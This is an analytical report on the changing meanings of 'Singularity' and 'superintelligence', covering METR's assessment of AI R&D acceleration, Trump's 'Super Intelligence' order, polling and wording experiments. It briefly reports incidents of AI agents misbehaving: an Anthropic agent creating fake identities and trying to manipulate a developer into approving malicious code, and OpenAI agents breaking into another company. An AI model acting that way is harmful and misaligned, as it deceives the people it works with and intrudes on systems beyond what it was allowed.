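The neuroscientist Anil Seth made a more general objection, quoted in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. He said that anyone standing on an exponential curve sees an impossibly steep slope ahead and an irrelevant flat stretch behind, so feeling that a critical moment has arrived is no evidence that it has. If capability doubles every year, the gain over the next ten years will be 1,024 times the gain over the last ten, and this is true at every point on the curve. Altman had used almost the same image in his essay to reassure readers that the change would feel manageable. But if he was right that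 progress follows one smooth exponential curve, no point on it can be an event horizon.

### A claim that can be checked

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Its researchers had spent eleven weeks examining internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen key staff. They investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, whether AI was the reason.

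To measure improvement, they used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. They estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval excludes 1, which would have meant no acceleration. Their overall judgement was less precise, and 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them.

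The cause is harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

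METR also listed reasons for doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in work that is hard to score, such as choosing a research question. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later rate look better by comparison. Another possibility is that a single invention sped up progress. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had sped up compared with a single straight trend from 2023. The best fit was two straight lines, with the steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. One invention could produce that pattern without any feedback loop, and METR agreed that causes other than AI's own research probably played a large part in late 2025.

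Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from fully checking the assessment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this but said that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up risked giving others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. One reason to trust METR's judgement is that, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its researchers had not foreseen a substantial acceleration.

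Despite these limits, METR named a quantity, a company and two periods to compare, and its result could have come out differently. Nobody can test "We are in the Singularity" this way, because it does not specify what to measure or how large a change would count. Even if Marcus and Stripe agreed on all the facts, Marcus could reject the claim and Stripe could accept it by using different definitions.

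Each of the three senses suggests a different test. If change is accelerating, a trend such as METR's should keep getting steeper. If an event horizon is close, good forecasters should be getting worse at predicting AI. For an intelligence explosion, AI must also be causing the acceleration. If later assessments found ratios of 3 and then 5, with AI still mainly responsible, that would be strong evidence of a runaway.

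### What the word's return did for AI risk work

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser worried that an AI researcher had stopped reading at the word "Singularity". By the end of 2026 a Nobel laureate had used the word at the end of a product launch, and Stripe's founders had used it in a letter to investors. People who warn about self-improving AI now sound much less like members of a small movement.

But the word, which once made people think of cranks, now makes them think of salesmen. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that Musk and others were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat", and NDTV reported that several experts saw talk of AGI as a marketing pitch. These are only a few opinions, and nobody seems to have measured how most AI researchers now react to the word.

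The clearest benefit is publicity. Axios introduced the "intelligence explosion" near the top of its article and explained recursive self-improvement. It also reported that an Anthropic agent had created fake identities during a test and tried to manipulate a real developer into approving malicious code. Shivam's explainer began with Altman's remark and went on to cover the speed of AI research, the break-ins and a statement in which more than 1,100 people at AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI down. The remark gave journalists a reason to connect the break-ins, which would have made news anyway, with the question of whether people or machines are building the next models.

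The slogan can also make the danger sound like good news. Altman called the singularity "awesome for the world" four days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company. The columnist Faisal Hoque found the contrast grotesque. The headline of his column, *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, adds that the man "couldn't be happier".

People who believe the Singularity has already begun may also conclude that it is too late to do anything about it. Steven Boykey Sidley, a South African technology writer who agrees with Altman, told TechCentral that all the regulation in the world was "not going to stop it now". If many people thought this way, the slogan would undermine AI risk work even among those who accept that AI is improving itself.

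People can use the word without taking this attitude, however. In his Oxford lecture, Clark said there were plausible ways for AI to kill everyone, and that slowing its development would probably be good if the world could do it together. According to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*, Hassabis spoke of a "precious window before AGI arrives". "Foothills" suits that message better than "event horizon", because someone in the foothills can still turn back. Dario Amodei, who has called on the industry to slow down, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential".

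Sceptics have also found the slogan easy to attack. Marcus spent most of his reply showing that various definitions did not apply. He said only near the end that AI could get out of control unless people took safety far more seriously, a point on which he and AI risk researchers largely agree. Crowcroft, too, called the singularity talk nonsense and then said that a time when AI does most of the work of improving AI was "slowly arriving". AI risk researchers would want to know how quickly it is arriving, but the argument about the word left little room for that question.

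METR's report prompted a different discussion, about the size of an effect. Mowshowitz wrote that the report had persuaded many people to expect powerful AI sooner, but his readers already follow AI closely, so their reaction may not be typical. McCandlish replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, told TechCentral that AI companies would at first hold much of the relevant evidence, so outsiders would partly depend on what the companies disclosed. Altman is therefore unusually well placed to know whether an intelligence explosion has started at OpenAI. Outsiders would learn far more from figures on how much of OpenAI's research AI now does, and how fast that share is growing, than they did from his remark on the podcast.

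## Whether replacement names keep their meaning

"Singularity" became hard to use because many people liked it and used it for different claims. People who wanted to discuss AI risk without it turned to narrower terms, and "superintelligence" became the most popular. For a little over a decade it kept roughly the meaning Nick Bostrom had given it. In September 2026, the US government adopted it as the official word for AI of every kind.

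### A word with a definition

In 2014, Bostrom, who avoided "singularity" because it had too many meanings, set two conditions for a superintelligence. It must think far better than people do, not just slightly better, and it must do so in nearly every field, which excludes even the strongest chess program. The definition contains no numbers, so people can argue about borderline cases. But it does not depend on when such a machine will arrive or whether an intelligence explosion will produce it, so people who disagreed about both could still use the word "superintelligence" in the same sense.

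AI companies then put the word into their names. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called his new company Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs a year later. According to 444's *Zuckerberg* (2025), a Hungarian news report, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote at the end of July 2025 that superintelligence was now in sight, but did not explain exactly what he meant by it. In *Meta's 'superintelligence' isn't here yet*, Duffy (2025) reported that Zuckerberg wanted everyone to have a personal superintelligence, which would leave them more time for "creating and connecting". Zuckerberg seemed to be describing a very good assistant rather than the machine Bostrom had written about, which might take over the world.

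But company leaders still used "superintelligence" for something that did not yet exist. Duffy explained it to CNN's readers as the theoretical point at which AI becomes smarter than all humans at all knowledge work. The companies' opponents used the word in much the same way. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The statement described superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The companies' use of the word may even have helped the campaign, because a firm with a superintelligence laboratory cannot easily claim that nobody is trying to build superintelligence.

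### "Super Intelligence" by order

President Donald Trump objected to the word "artificial". At an AI summit in July 2025, he said that he disliked "artificial" anything and that the technology was "pure genius", according to The Daily Beast's *Now Trump Wants to Rename Artificial Intelligence to This*. He later asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". More than 50,000 people voted and 65 percent preferred "super", according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*. If "superior" had won, the government's term would have differed from the researchers' term. Nothing in this history suggests that Trump meant to redefine Bostrom's term.

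On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reproduces the full text. Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, and the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. The opening section describes technologies that "far exceed what was envisioned" when researchers first spoke of artificial intelligence.

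Trump's definition of "Super Intelligence" is much less demanding than the term's usual meaning in the field. For now, it covers whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. § 9401*) defines that as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "a given set of human-defined objectives", which is broad enough to include a spam filter.

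The order changed very little in law. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), advised companies that it amends no statute, puts no obligations on private parties and carries no penalty. Agencies do not have to rewrite old regulations, contracts or grants. In a post on 8 October, Trump called anyone who still said "Artificial Intelligence" "THE ENEMY", but he specified no consequences, according to The Korea Times' *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026).

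Trump's executive order gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new statutory definition of "Super Intelligence" and assess whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. The new definition must reflect the capabilities praised in the order's opening section. The order does not require anyone to publish the proposal, and only Congress can enact it. If Congress adopted a definition that covered only the most capable systems, laws that now apply to ordinary software could stop covering it. Mondaq's legal analysis, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, also warns that federal language may diverge from state laws and international standards.

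California Governor Gavin Newsom almost immediately told the state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. She found that federal agencies mostly adopted the new name but used it inconsistently. A State Department page describes one project as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The government's AI website still offers "AI Education" under the title *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*.

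### Telling the two uses apart

Six days before the order, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". If "superintelligence" is used in Bostrom's sense, this would mean refusing international control over machines far more capable than any person. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* makes clear that he meant AI in general. Someone could hold either position, and a reader can't tell from his sentence alone which one he held.

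The White House and Senator Bernie Sanders disagree about how far to restrain AI, but they also use "superintelligence" to mean different things. The White House promises dominance in AI technology as a whole, while Sanders demands a ban on a kind of machine that most experts think nobody has built.

Journalists and politicians have had to improvise ways to distinguish the two meanings of "superintelligence". Late in 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. Common Dreams told readers that he was not using Trump's "inane alternative word" for AI. Representative Ted Lieu, defending Bostrom's meaning but using Trump's spelling, promised that from 2027 Congress would not say "SI" except for a model close to "the high bar of super intelligence".

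Giella explains that the industry usually writes "superintelligence", while Trump writes "Super Intelligence". The two sound the same, and writers don't consistently distinguish them in print. MeriTalk printed Trump's term as one word in its report on Kratsios's speech and as two a week later in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The difference also disappears in some translations. The Swiss report *Trump will Bezeichnung KI in US-Dokumenten verbieten*, from cash.ch, translates Trump's phrase as "Superintelligenz", which is also the ordinary German word for Bostrom's idea.

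Some companies have added to the confusion. Elon Musk announced that SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI, would become SpaceXSI, its second new name in a year, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο Τραμπ χαρακτηρίζει «εχθρούς» όσους επιμένουν στον όρο «τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* (2026). The company's "Super Intelligence" division rents out computing capacity and runs the chatbot Grok. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches 'Financeable' Chips* puts the division's revenue at $7.6 billion, and an investor could easily conclude that it already sells superintelligence. Sam Altman ruled out renaming OpenAI, and his colleague Greg Brockman used the term "artificial intelligence" in front of Trump at the White House.

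The Talking Points Memo opinion article *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* argues that the new usage "normalizes the danger", because once officials speak of superintelligence as something for America to build, people will stop asking whether to build it and ask only how to win the race. This is plausible, but two months after the order politicians were still calling loudly for a ban. A smaller problem is already visible, since anyone who warns about superintelligence in the United States may first have to explain which kind they mean.

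The old meaning may yet recover. Newsbeast's *«Θα απαγορεύσουμε επίσημα τον όρο "Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη"»* reports that most American news organisations still say "AI" and that the Associated Press has kept "artificial intelligence" in its style guide. In The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?*, the ethicist Simon Coghlan doubted that the new name would stick, because it exaggerates what AI can do now. Everyone who refuses to call AI "super intelligence" helps preserve Bostrom's meaning of the word, whether or not they care about AI risk.

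### Does ambiguity pay?

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) offers a theory of why such words spread. Many words are polysemous, which means they have several related meanings. Polysemy is innocent when a speaker only leaves some flexibility in a word, but it becomes strategic when the speaker conveys different meanings to different audiences or keeps the option of denying one of them.

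Their main target is a practice they call "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight". A researcher or company gives a familiar word a narrow technical definition, benefits when the public understands it in the familiar sense, and falls back on the definition when challenged. For example, an "agent" in everyday life is somebody who deliberates and can bear responsibility, but in AI it can be a language model running in a loop with some tools. A company can advertise its product as something that deliberates and, if anything goes wrong, say that "agent" only meant the loop. This can be glosslighting even if nobody intends to deceive, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable and institutions reward the people who cause it.

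In these examples the technical meaning is modest and the popular one is grand. "Singularity" is mostly the reverse. Its technical senses, a runaway growth of intelligence or a future that nobody can predict, are drastic, while its popular sense is often little more than rapid progress. When Demis Hassabis said the singularity "means the era that we're in", he was retreating to the loose everyday sense, which let him excite listeners with the strong claim while having to defend only the weak one. So the theory fits the company leaders of 2025 and 2026 quite well, once it allows for a retreat from the technical meaning to the popular one.

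It fits the Singularity Institute less well. The popular meaning brought the institute crowds and famous speakers, and its staff could always say that their own argument did not need Kurzweil's curves. But saying so did little good, since the people they most wanted to reach often dismissed the institute before hearing it. By 2012 the institute was losing supporters because of the ambiguity, and it sold the name.

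Trump's order closely matches this pattern. Its opening section refers to "limitless opportunities" and a new era, while its definition comes from the existing statute. The order states this definition openly, but LaCroix and colleagues argue that a disclaimer does not excuse a term that will predictably mislead people. Confusion was predictable here because the phrase already had "a very specific meaning in the tech world", as Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, pointed out at the time. The old term was also promotional, as John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to attract attention and money to a summer workshop.

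The theory has two weaknesses here. First, because it doesn't require intent, it covers a great many words, including "work" and "energy", which physicists gave technical meanings that differ from the everyday ones. LaCroix and colleagues reply that the harm has to be foreseeable and serious. The second weakness is that this depends on what readers come to believe, and they present no measurements of that for either "singularity" or "superintelligence".

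They also translate "superintelligence" in a glossary as a "speculative (non-existent) scaling trajectory", which gives their opinion of the idea instead of defining it. A thing can be well defined without existing, and people who want to prohibit it need the definition. LaCroix and colleagues hold that hopes and fears about superintelligence both generate hype for the sake of capital. That may explain why a company uses the word, but not why campaigners use it to try to stop the companies from reaching their declared goal.

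### Bodies that changed their names

The psychologist Steven Pinker coined the phrase "euphemism treadmill" for a pattern in which people replace a tainted word and the new one soon becomes tainted too, because the taint came from their attitude to the thing the word names. If he is right, a new name usually helps only for a while. Four other organizations close to the AI risk debate have changed their names since 2008, and none seems to have measured the effect.

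The World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce had founded in 1998, became Humanity+ in 2008 because its leaders wanted a more humane public image. A critic could still take the plus sign to mean that humanity as it is falls short, the idea that made transhumanism suspect. The group went on publishing the *Transhumanist Declaration*, so anyone who looked up the organisation quickly found the old word, and critics continued to treat it as part of the same movement.

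Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and that the institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. Some critics regretted the loss of work on discrimination. Others suspected the change was meant to please Washington, because three days earlier the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The institute's focus did narrow, but its research on AI risk continued, and that July it launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research.

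The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with using national security as a pretext for regulation and censorship. Critics concluded that the government now cared more about helping the industry than restraining it, and Lutnick's explanation gave them good reason to. But the center kept the job of testing models for dangers in cybersecurity and biology. In both countries, the new name reflected the politicians' priorities more than the testers' daily work. The American center may be renamed again, since the 2026 order left unclear what would happen to agencies with "AI" in their names.

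Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder of AI risk research, became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It explained that it now advised many donors rather than mainly one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and that a coefficient multiplies whatever is next to it. A suspicious reader may wonder whether it also wanted to distance itself from a name that critics of effective altruism had made notorious. It continued to fund work on AI safety, but anyone tracing its grants now has to know both names, which is a minor inconvenience.

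### The choices and what they cost

An organisation can defend its main term when the meaning starts to change. Yudkowsky tried this with "Singularity" as early as 2000, in a letter to a programmers' magazine, but five years later a bestseller reached far more readers than he could. To succeed, a defender has to reach more people than those who are changing the meaning. Defending a term also takes time that could have gone into the argument, and outsiders may hear only a squabble about words.

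Qualifying the word is easier. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar called their bill the Ban *Artificial Superintelligence* Act, and the extra adjective makes people unlikely to think they want to outlaw spam filters. Companies can add adjectives too, as Zuckerberg did with "personal". Legislators can also write a definition into a bill. If the bill passed, its definition would override Trump's, which applies "except where otherwise provided by law". Qualifiers work less well in conversation and headlines, where people tend to drop them.

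A replacement name lets people leave behind the old word's associations, but it also loses whatever recognition the old word had. It may also look evasive. And if it succeeds, others will want to use it. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" has a fairly careful definition, but "transformative" is a favourite word in press releases, and the phrase "transformative capabilities" appears as praise for AI in Trump's order. Words that sound exciting are the most likely to lose their meaning, so an ugly phrase such as "recursive self-improvement" may keep its meaning longer.

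The remaining choice is a name that means little. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott, later one of Chalmers's critics, objected to programmers who labelled parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He advised them to use a label like "G0034" and then see whether they could convince anyone that the program understood something. MIRI's deliberately general name follows the same principle, as does Coefficient Giving, more or less. There is little in such a name to distort, but strangers learn nothing from it, so the staff have to explain what they do.

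For an organisation, that drawback is often acceptable because it can state its claims in full elsewhere. But people who want to warn the public have to name the danger itself, and if the warning succeeds, politicians and advertisers will start using that name too.

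## How widely the idea has spread and what wording does to opinion

Four months after the release of ChatGPT, Morning Consult asked 2,203 American adults how much they had seen, read or heard about "AI singularity" (*National Tracking Poll #2304010*, 2023). Twelve percent answered "a lot", 29 percent "some", 27 percent "not much" and 32 percent "nothing at all". Two in five therefore said they had heard at least some about it, compared with three in five for AGI. Twenty percent of men had heard a lot, compared with 5 percent of women. The same was true of 42 percent of people who used AI every week and 4 percent of those who had not used it in the past month.

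The true figures are probably lower, because some people tell pollsters they have heard of almost anything. Pollsters can measure this by asking about an invented term, but Morning Consult did not. Its question also defined the singularity as the point at which AGI exceeds human intelligence, so the poll cannot show what people had thought the word meant. That definition does not quite match any of the word's three senses, because it does not require an exponential curve, an unpredictable future or a runaway process.

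Morning Consult then asked whether existing AI tools could achieve the singularity, and 61 percent said they definitely or probably could. Its summary was titled *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*. But 59 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about the singularity, and 67 percent had not used any AI application in the past month. Many were presumably guessing, influenced by the question's opening statement that technology companies had claimed to see signs of AGI.

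The poll found almost equal concern about AI achieving the singularity (58 percent) and AGI (59 percent). This doesn't show that the word "singularity" is harmless, because the same people answered both questions, and the questions described different events. Nearly two-thirds of those aware of AGI or the singularity wanted a pause in developing advanced AI, compared with slightly over half of the general public. People who follow AI news are likely to know these terms and may also worry more, so learning the terms may not have changed anyone's mind.

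A later survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, asked about the idea without using the word "Singularity". *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports that few Americans thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. Yet 49 percent expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. Many Americans apparently expect machines to surpass people soon, but through steady progress rather than an intelligence explosion.

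### Thirty years of one newspaper

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) provides the longest record of press coverage. Eric Horvitz had co-chaired the sceptical Asilomar panel seven years earlier. He and Ethan Fast collected more than three million *New York Times* articles published from January 1986 to the middle of 2016, and kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each of the roughly 8,000 remaining paragraphs, rated how optimistic it was and ticked any hopes and fears they found in it. The hopes included a singularity that would benefit humanity, for example by making people immortal, and the fears included one that would harm humanity, for example by replacing or killing people.

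Fast and Horvitz did not report how often the workers found mentions of the singularity, but they did report that a related fear, that people will lose control of AI, appeared only 231 times in thirty years. The share of AI articles expressing that fear more than tripled from the 1980s to the 2010s. If the singularity was about as common, the newspaper mentioned it roughly eight times a year among some 100,000 articles, so a few extra articles could look like a trend.

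The method also makes paragraphs about the singularity hard to count. Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if just one of the three workers chose it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, it missed none of the relevant ones, but about a fifth of those it selected were wrong. Requiring two votes removed these errors but missed 41 percent of the relevant paragraphs. Workers probably disagreed more about the singularity than about military uses. They were also labelling the idea rather than the word, so a paragraph could count without containing "singularity". A paragraph on Kurzweil's hope of living forever would not count unless it mentioned AI or robots.

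The study is more reliable on AI as a whole. Coverage rose steeply from late 2009, and optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. Fast and Horvitz did not know what caused the rise, but noted that it followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the Asilomar meeting. To see whether the newspaper reflected wider opinion, they trained a program to find the fear of losing control of AI in five years of posts on the discussion site Reddit. The fear became more common there too.

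### What searches and membership counts measure

Google's free tools can plot how often "singularity" appears in scanned books or in searches, but nobody seems to have published a count that separates its meanings. Mathematicians and physicists use the word constantly, physicists mostly for what lies inside a black hole. It is also the title of a 2010 shooting game and of a 2018 song by the Korean pop group BTS, whose fans could easily cause a larger peak in searches than anything an AI researcher says. Searching for "technological singularity" would exclude most of these other uses, but it would also miss Altman and Musk, who just said "the singularity". Even a rise in searches after Altman's remark in July 2026 would mainly show that people wanted to know what he meant.

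Search figures can also make a concern look rarer than it is. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after hundreds of experts signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Yet around 60 percent of people told pollsters they were concerned about losing control of AI. Worried people may not type a campaigner's phrase into a search engine. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

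The Reddit forum r/singularity had 3,809,357 members in January 2026 or shortly before, according to Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To*, a page that tracks such forums. By July, The Hive Index's *About r/singularity* listed roughly 4.0 million, about 240,000 (around 6 percent) more than a year earlier. This growth came before Altman said that the singularity had arrived.

Joining r/singularity takes one click and doesn't require agreeing with the forum's description of itself. That description sounds like a creed, with a prediction that superintelligence will come soon and a call for people to act deliberately to make sure the Singularity benefits humanity. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of how people discuss chatbots online, sampled r/singularity alongside forums for Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists, but described it as a place to discuss technology and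 the future.

Many members of r/singularity may hardly take part. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) examined a similar forum and found that the number of posts did not rise with the number of subscribers. The 89,346 people who had posted there had typically done so only once. Membership of the Singularity Network, a smaller forum that exists to spread awareness of the Singularity, might be a better sign of commitment. It has 3,505 members, fewer than one for every thousand in r/singularity. This comparison probably understates the number of believers, since most of them would rather talk where more people can reply.

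### Changing only the word

No published experiment appears to have tested how the word "Singularity" affects opinion. The nearest evidence comes from Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), who ran two experiments on more ordinary terms for systems that make decisions, in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*. In the first, 397 people, most of them British, answered questions about one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "an algorithm" and "a computer program", with no further information. They thought artificial intelligence was more like a human being than most of the others, and harder to control than a computer program or a robot. The choice of term accounted for 44 percent of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 18 percent in how competent it seemed and 14 percent in how controllable it seemed.

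These effects are large, but people had no information about the system beyond the words. Someone who reads "computer" and someone who reads "sophisticated statistical model" will reasonably imagine different things. When Langer and colleagues asked the same people whether the system would be better than a human at each of 13 tasks, such as forecasting the weather or diagnosing mental illness, the answers depended heavily on the task, and the term made no significant difference.

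The second experiment kept more of the description constant. Each of 622 people read an account of a system that either chose which machine part a factory worker should check or judged a call-centre worker from recorded conversations. For each task, only the system's name varied. People trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence", and thought the algorithm and the statistical model were fairer. The name had no effect on answers to a longer set of seven questions about whether the procedure was just.

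No term received the most favourable ratings in every story. "Sophisticated statistical model" received the most favourable ratings for judging employees and the least favourable for assigning checks. Only about 44 people read each combination of name and story, so some of this reversal may be due to chance.

Together, the two experiments suggest that a name matters most to people who know little else about what it names. The researcher who, by Luke Muehlhauser's account, stopped reading at "Singularity" was in roughly that position. The name should matter less to someone who has read a full page of argument and has other things to judge by.

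Researchers could find out what people think "Singularity" means by adapting an earlier survey. In June 2018 the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It gave each person one of four terms at random (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and asked which of ten applications used it (*Appendix C*). A similar survey could give people "the Singularity" or "an intelligence explosion" and ask them to choose its meaning from a list of claims. This would show how many people think of Kurzweil's curves, which so far is known only from anecdotes.

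### Changing the message

Campaigners have tested messages about AI risk more often than names for it. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work in campaigning and policy, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. The team wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 random sets of four and chose the most and least compelling message in every set. Messages about jobs ranked highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last.

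The method forces people to choose, so it reveals differences that ordinary ratings hide. But its scores are only relative, and the message in last place may still influence people. It also measures what people expect to do, which often differs from what they do. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could greatly lower a theme's score. Mental health scored low largely because of a single message about a chatbot that had been a good therapist until it made its user doubt what was real.

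Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Events less than a year later suggest that its effectiveness depends on the examples available. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

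For the second round, Engagious replaced the famous names with the story of the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. Risks that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well. Participants also began to mention *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thought they may have been encouraged by an admission in the new script that the danger sounded like science fiction. Supporters of the Singularity Institute had feared such associations, but participants still took the danger seriously.

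This is weak evidence about the effect of any single change. Engagious did not publish the size of its groups, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. But the most obvious difference between the two scripts is a real incident, and AI researchers had likewise become more concerned as the technology advanced. Participants in the first round had already supported all six policies Engagious proposed, including a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

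### Whether catastrophe crowds out other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes.

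The headlines about catastrophe raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. They did not reduce belief that AI could cause present harms such as bias and misinformation, and in the first experiment that belief rose by 0.18 points. People rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read.

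One result did suggest a distraction from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe judged that present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, which was larger, found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which was also compatible with no effect. The experiments therefore do not rule out a small distraction, but they give no consistent evidence of one.

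Survey respondents can rate every danger nine out of ten, but ministers and editors have to choose between dangers because their budgets and pages are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the finding about individuals but notes that it leaves open how such narratives affect funding, regulation and the choice of experts. The critics' claim about institutions may still be true, but they can no longer support it by assuming that readers can worry about only one danger.

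### An experiment on the name itself

A direct test would show people the same one-page summary of AI risk research with one of three names at the top, chosen at random: the Institute for Singularity Research, the Institute for AI Safety Research or the Institute for Computing Research. The summary would describe the danger in plain words and never mention a singularity. All three institutes would be fictitious, so that no reader already had an opinion of them, and the experimenters would explain this afterwards. The third name is deliberately dull, like the one MIRI chose in 2013.

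Participants would first see the name and the opening paragraph, and could then read on or stop for the same pay. Most surveys in practice pay people to read everything, which would remove the effect Muehlhauser was worried about. The invitation must also leave out the name, because people put off by it would not reply and so would be missing from the results. Participants who stopped reading early would still have to answer the remaining questions, so that their opinions are counted too.

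The experimenters would record three things:

- whether the person read on
- which claims the person thought the summary made, from a list that includes a false one about computing power growing exponentially
- how likely the person thought the argument was to be correct, on a scale from 1 to 5

The second outcome measures distortion. If more people chose the false claim when the Singularity name was used, the name would be making them mistake the institute's argument for Kurzweil's.

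The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. In the third of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, five alarming headlines moved opinion by 0.25 points, and one word in a name will probably do less. Suppose the experimenters want to detect half as much, 0.125 points, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.25. The difference is then a tenth of a standard deviation, which statisticians write as d = 0.1. The number of people needed for each name is

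n = 2 × (2.394 + 0.842)² / d²

The first number in the brackets sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent across all three comparisons between names. The second gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Because AI researchers' time is more expensive, a study of them could use whether they stop reading as its main outcome and aim to detect a larger difference.

| Group | Difference to detect | People per name | Total |
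|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.125 points on a five-point scale | 2,094 | 6,282 |
| AI researchers | 20 percent stop reading instead of 10 percent | 262 | 786 |

Finding no difference among the public would also be informative. With this many people, the margin of error would be about 0.08 points either way, so the experimenters could rule out all but a very small effect on belief.

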